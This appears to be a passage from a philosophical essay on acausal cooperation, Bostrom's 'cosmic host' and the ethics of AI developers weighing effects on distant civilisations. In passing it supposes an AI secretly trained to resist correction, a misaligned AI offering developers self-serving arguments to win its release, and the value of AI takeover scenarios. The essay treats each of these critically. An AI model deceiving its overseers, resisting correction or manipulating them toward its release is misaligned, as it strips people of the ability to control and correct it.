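Even if norms exist, we may be unable to discover them. Thinking harder can't necessarily establish whether there is a host, let alone what it wants, and a superintelligence might need evidence such as a signal from space. The critic offers some principles that many cooperative civilisations might accept: keeping their beliefs accurate, giving some weight to every being whose welfare matters, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating in proportion to how strongly their choices are linked, and avoiding irreversible steps.

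Much of this list is already familiar from human ethics, so following it would change little about how we act. A more specific guess, such as Bostrom's suggestion that we secure resources for the cosmic order, would change more but could easily be wrong. The futurist John Smart has proposed that advanced civilisations avoid contact because contact would make younger ones too alike. A host that valued such variety might want us to leave other worlds alone.

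Bostrom's best reply is that builders need only make an AI that is willing to look for the norms and follow them, since it will be much better than they are at discovering them. This requires far less of builders than working out the norms themselves, but they must still ensure that the AI doesn't mistake an imagined host for a real one.

The host may also not exist yet, if humanity is among the first civilisations to reach this stage. Bostrom counts the superintelligences that humans might create as possible future members of the host. If they turned out to be its only members, following the host's preferences would mean following the preferences of whatever we had built, which would give builders no guidance on what to build.

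### What remains without acausal influence

A builder who follows CDT can ignore a distant host's predictions but not a simulator's wishes, because a simulator could reward or punish her directly and might continue the lives of people who have died. However, those wishes might have nothing to do with wider cosmic norms, and a simulator that wanted to see what we do without interference might give her no clue about what it wants.

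In a more familiar case, Earth's AI might later meet aliens, and it would help to build one that they could live with. The AI could learn many of their norms when it met them, so its builders would not have to guess these in advance. The builders would have more reason to worry about what it did before then, such as wiping out life on other planets, because it could not undo this after learning that others objected.

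The moral grounds depend less on decision theory. The passenger who leaves the window open needn't expect anything in return, and a person can defer to a better judge who will never know about it. But without contact or acausal coordination, distant civilisations would agree only if they happened to develop similar values. Such agreement would not be a norm under the critic's definition, because none of them would be relying on the others to comply.

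The builder could still follow two pieces of Bostrom's advice without believing that anyone far away is predicting her choice. He suggests considering how our plans would look to a disinterested observer, or to a being that had evolved differently. He also suggests keeping resources available, and staying willing to use them for moral ends, until we can hear from the host or come closer to matching its knowledge.

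## Moral objections to steering AI by its distant effects

It might be wrong for a developer to change her AI to benefit distant civilisations, even if those civilisations exist, her choices are good evidence about theirs, and the change would benefit them. The resources she would use belong partly to people who have never heard of acausal influence, and those people would also bear some of the risk.

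### Deciding on behalf of humanity

Suppose the change adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that an AI takeover kills everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is eight million expected deaths. The developer would impose this risk on people who never agreed to it, and followers of causal decision theory (CDT) would reject her reason if she explained it.

Her best reply is that she can't avoid deciding for other people. An AI that ignores distant civilisations also reflects a choice that nobody voted on, and developers already settle many questions about their systems' values without asking the public. But some choices leave people much more room to disagree than others.

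One company could announce that its AI will leave a tenth of the stars it reaches unused until people have decided, through some public process, whether to share them. Another could secretly train its AI to give a tenth of the stars to alien values and to resist anyone who tries to stop it. If the theory behind both policies turned out to be wrong, people could cancel the first policy and use the stars, but under the second they would lose them for good. The second company would also have built an AI that deceives people and resists correction, which would be dangerous whatever it did with the stars.

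Keeping a policy secret doesn't help distant civilisations, since they can't see whether it is public. It only stops people on Earth from objecting. The case for making a policy permanent is stronger, because a permanent policy would benefit distant civilisations even if the people who end up controlling an aligned AI didn't want it to consider ECL at all. Some supporters of ECL want to act early partly because of that possibility. But the people in control would be refusing to give away something that is at least partly theirs, so their likely refusal is a poor reason to bind them before they can be heard.

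Evidential reasoning also counts against a developer imposing a disputed theory on her own civilisation. If she does so, that is evidence that developers elsewhere impose their own theories, some of which will be much worse. Even Bostrom, who wants AI to respect cosmic norms, expects good citizens to contribute without using illegitimate means.

The objection is much weaker if the change would matter only after humans had lost control of the AI. A disposition to share the stars would then take nothing that people would otherwise have had. The developer would still need to make sure that the disposition didn't make losing control more likely.

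### Whether vast numbers outweigh people alive now

A decision made openly could still sacrifice people alive today if distant interests outweighed theirs. If every being counts equally and distant beings vastly outnumber those on Earth, even a tiny chance of helping them might seem to justify almost any sacrifice here.

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however small, is better than any certain benefit, however large. In a well-known example from Bostrom in 2013, if Earth could support another 10¹⁶ human lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives on average, making it a hundred times as important as directly saving a million people.

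This conclusion is hard to avoid consistently, though many people find it absurd. A 99% chance of saving a thousand people seems better than saving one for certain. Reducing the probability by a hundredth of its current value while multiplying the number of people by another thousand seems better still. After about 1,375 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a million. Someone who would rather save the one person for certain must reject at least one of the steps, although each looks much like the one before.

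Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that avoiding fanaticism creates other problems. For example, the ranking of two options can depend on events that neither would affect, even events in ancient Egypt. There may be a middle position. According to a forum *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he recommends that sceptics adopt "permissivism", under which a person's preferences have gaps and are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. A developer could then decline to gamble with people's lives at very long odds without claiming that every such gamble is wrong.

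Supporters of ECL reply that they are not relying on long odds. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, imagines a person who can either rescue one stranger for certain or spin a roulette wheel that has a one in 37 chance of rescuing 38. Spinning saves slightly more people on average but usually saves nobody. Suppose a million people in different places face this choice, each with a separate wheel, and all choose alike. If they all spin, they will rescue about 1,027,000 people on average instead of 1,000,000, and they have a more than 99.99% chance of rescuing more people than if they all played safe. An EDT agent who cares about everyone equally should therefore spin, even if she dislikes risk. With infinitely many such people, Wilkinson argues, spinning is certain to turn out better.

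The wheels in this example stop independently. Wilkinson's result also allows some dependence between outcomes, provided the correlation between them fades towards zero with distance. Many of the uncertainties about AI don't meet this condition, because how hard it is to align an AI, or what makes a system conscious, may be the same everywhere.

When many developers adopt the same policy, the risk of doing net harm overall falls if the policy succeeds or fails independently in each world, but not if its success depends on a fact that is the same in every world. In the earlier example, a policy has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If a million developers adopt it and the outcomes are independent, they will almost certainly do about two million units of net good. If the outcomes all depend on the same fact, there is a 60% chance that they do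 ten million units of good and a 40% chance that they do ten million units of harm. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the risk of doing harm is as high as it was for a single developer.

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, extends the appeal to large numbers to people who think EDT is probably wrong. In its version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds a single dose of a life-saving cure, and the other holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Taking both boxes saves one more life according to CDT, while taking only the second saves 8.8 more lives on average according to EDT.

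Suppose the agent is 99% confident in CDT and weighs each theory's stakes by her confidence in it. She should take both boxes, because the weighted stakes are 0.99 for taking both and 0.088 for taking one. But suppose many other people face the same choice, and her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does too by one percentage point. With about 1,025 such people, she should take one box instead. In an infinite universe, any confidence in EDT above zero could be enough.

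This wager looks fanatical when confidence in EDT is tiny. Adding more agents doesn't change that, because it doesn't make EDT more likely to be true. Some supporters of ECL are also uncomfortable betting on a theory one finds absurd, but they answer that the arguments against CDT are too good for anyone to be that confident in CDT. MacAskill and colleagues themselves leave open whether people should hedge between decision theories at all.

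Neither argument shows that a developer may sacrifice the people around her. Wilkinson ranks outcomes, and he notes that a ranking settles what we ought to do only in some cases, such as when we can help others without breaking a moral constraint or neglecting a special relationship. MacAskill and colleagues likewise assume an altruist who faces no such constraints. Both arguments therefore leave out constraints such as a duty not to endanger people without their consent.

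Correlation also multiplies the losses. If a developer endangers her own population for the sake of distant beings, that is evidence that similar developers endanger theirs, so a million correlated developers would put a million populations at risk. As in the helping condition, a larger universe increases both the benefits and the losses, so its size alone can't show that distant interests outweigh a developer's duties to her own population.

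Comparing outcomes by their totals doesn't work in an infinite universe. If infinitely many people each gain two dollars instead of one, ordinary arithmetic gives the same infinite total, so it seems to make no difference how much anyone helps. Wilkinson and MacAskill's group both avoid this problem by comparing totals within a region around some point as the region grows. One outcome is better than another if its total eventually becomes higher and stays higher.

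This rule gives sensible answers in the cases above, but MacAskill and colleagues admit that a leading version of it conflicts with the very plausible principle that if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the first while nobody is worse off, the first world is better. Another approach gives a being less moral weight the longer the computer program needed to single it out. That can keep the totals finite, but it makes the weight depend partly on the choice of programming language.

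Anyone who believes in an infinite universe faces these problems, including people who never think about acausal influence. The problems matter especially to a developer who would put living people at risk in order to benefit infinitely many others, because she would be relying on sums that nobody yet knows how to do.

### Favouring one's own species

A developer might say that she cares more about humans. Bostrom compares caring only about humans and other life on Earth to the selfishness of someone who pursues only her own interests. He adds that it may be worse, because we rank so far below the members of the cosmic host.

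Families offer a more sympathetic comparison. Most people think a mother may spend her savings on her own children even if other children need the money more, but not that she may rob the other children. By the same standard, partiality toward humans allows AI builders to put human safety first and gives them a strong reason to protect people from an AI takeover. It is a much weaker reason to let their AI wipe out life on other planets or seize every galaxy it can reach.

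Finnveden describes his advice about ECL as guidance for people whose values are only partly universe-wide, on what the universe-wide part should bargain for. Suppose a developer gives 70% of her moral allegiance to people alive now and 30% to universe-wide values. If she multiplied each share by what was at stake, the universe-wide part would decide almost everything, because it has so much more to gain. If the two parts bargained like parties in a coalition government, the universe-wide part would have limited influence. It might give up any plan that endangered people in exchange for a rule that the AI must not destroy alien life, which would take little from people.

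Bargaining is the better model here. MacAskill and colleagues can compare the stakes under EDT and CDT because both theories can use the same values and differ only in the probabilities. A morality that favours humans and an impartial one differ in the values themselves, and philosophers have no agreed way to put such moralities on a common scale. The developer therefore can't assume that the morality that assigns larger numbers to the stakes should decide what to do.

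Finnveden leaves open whether ECL works in the usual way for someone whose values are a messy compromise. He also doubts that ECL would make him less selfish, because learning how large the future could be had already moved him about as far as abstract arguments about stakes can.

People may have a reason to be generous even if they aren't impartial. Christiano suggests that ECL roughly agrees with a more ordinary rule, that it is better to be kind to those who would have been kind to you if your positions had been reversed. A person can accept this rule and still care most about her own species.

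### Motivated reasoning

A builder could use these arguments to justify almost anything it already wants to do. A company racing its rivals could cite Bostrom's view that the host may dislike delays that might prevent superintelligence from ever being built. A company that had fallen behind could call for a pause, citing his suggestion that the host may prefer us to solve alignment first. Someone who had given up on alignment could say that an AI takeover would not be so bad, since a host made up of misaligned AIs might welcome another misaligned AI.

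Finnveden's careful version of the last argument supports a much more limited conclusion. If our choices correlate with those of distant misaligned AIs, an AI takeover on Earth might have some value, because it could advance goals that many of those AIs share. But the argument applies mainly to takeovers by AIs that care about what happens across the universe and are sympathetic to ECL.

Suppose a future under human control is worth 100 units, a takeover by an AI of that kind is worth 50 (about the most Finnveden would expect), and any other takeover is worth nothing. If one takeover in five would involve such an AI, a takeover is worth 10 units on average, so preventing one gains 90. If our choices don't correlate with those of distant AIs at all, preventing a takeover gains 100.

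Christiano, who takes ECL seriously, once guessed that answering all the important questions about it would be worth 5–10% as much as learning how to align AI. He later thought that some of the figures behind this guess were too low. Even so, the guess doesn't support treating ECL as a substitute for alignment.

Developers' self-serving mistakes about what distant civilisations want are hard to catch because those civilisations cannot correct them. These mistakes may also be widespread, since agents who reason alike probably share biases. A developer who persuades herself that racing to build AI is justified has some evidence that developers elsewhere have done the same, so their errors will add up instead of cancelling out. A misaligned AI could also exploit the difficulty of catching these mistakes by offering its developers whichever argument about distant civilisations favoured its release.

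A company could protect itself by requiring every plan to pass an ordinary safety review that ignores distant effects. It could then use those effects to choose among the plans that pass, but never to approve one that fails. Before relying on an argument about distant effects, it could also ask someone with the opposite interest to argue for the opposite conclusion from the same premises. If that case is equally convincing, the company should give the original argument no weight. Publishing the reasoning would let outsiders try this too.

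If distant effects ever did justify an extra risk to people, a company that followed the first rule would wrongly refuse to take it. That seems acceptable while estimates of the most important quantities are little more than guesses.

### Effects that nobody can predict

Builders can't avoid affecting other civilisations by ignoring them. Aliens will have less room if humanity survives and spreads through space than if it dies out. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old and may support new life for hundreds of billions of years more, so many civilisations may not have appeared yet. In one model, expanding civilisations keep growing until they meet, and any that came from Earth would probably meet several others.

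Some writers therefore argue for "cosmic AI safety", which would consider how AI might affect other civilisations, either through direct contact or acausally. They accept that nobody yet knows how to do this well.

A sceptic replies that we certainly influence these civilisations but have no idea whether we make things better or worse. An AI designed to cooperate might prevent a war between galaxies, or it might help a cruel civilisation expand. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance cluelessness.

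The advocates answer that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the reasons for and against an action balanced exactly, so even weak evidence should settle the question. That is a good answer to someone who puts the chance of a good effect at exactly 50%, but not to someone who can't give a precise figure. Suppose she can say only that the chance lies between 30% and 70%. A little evidence might move the range to between 32% and 72%, but she still couldn't say that a good effect was more likely than a bad one.

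The same difficulty affects the correlations behind ECL, since some distant agents may tend to do the opposite of what we do. Wilkinson and MacAskill's group think such agents are a minority, because the people we know are mostly somewhat like us and we have no reason to think we are unusual. MacAskill and colleagues add that it would be a striking coincidence if these agents were as numerous as those who tend to act as we do. A critic points out that even if the groups differ in size, the good and bad news cancel out in a developer's calculation if she thinks either group is equally likely to be the larger, by similar margins.

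Uncertainty about distant effects can also outweigh what we know about nearby ones. Suppose an AI developer is considering an ordinary safety measure that will do 1 unit of good if acausal influence isn't real. If it is real, she can say only that the measure's total effect lies between 500 units of harm and 1,000 units of good. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that acausal influence is real, her overall estimate ranges from about 49 units of harm to 101 units of good, so she no longer knows whether the measure is worth taking.

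She could respond by acting as if acausal influence didn't exist, because otherwise she wouldn't know what to do. Some supporters of ECL dislike this response, because the same principle would let people assume away anything they found too hard to calculate. They also point out that the uncertainty remains whether or not she takes part in ECL.

A more modest response is for her to decide by the foreseeable effects when the unforeseeable ones give no clear direction. This is disputable, because she can't show that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. But it gives her some guidance, and it keeps speculation about distant galaxies from weakening her duty to people she can see she is endangering.

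Cluelessness is a stronger objection to some policies than to others. Giving Earth's AI the goals of distant AIs requires detailed beliefs about what those AIs want and how they would respond, while having it avoid destroying alien life requires far fewer assumptions. Advocates of cosmic AI safety also argue that a single action may be easier to assess than humanity's total effect on the universe, and that later research could improve our estimates. If it does, later developers can act on the better estimates only where earlier ones left their policies open to change.
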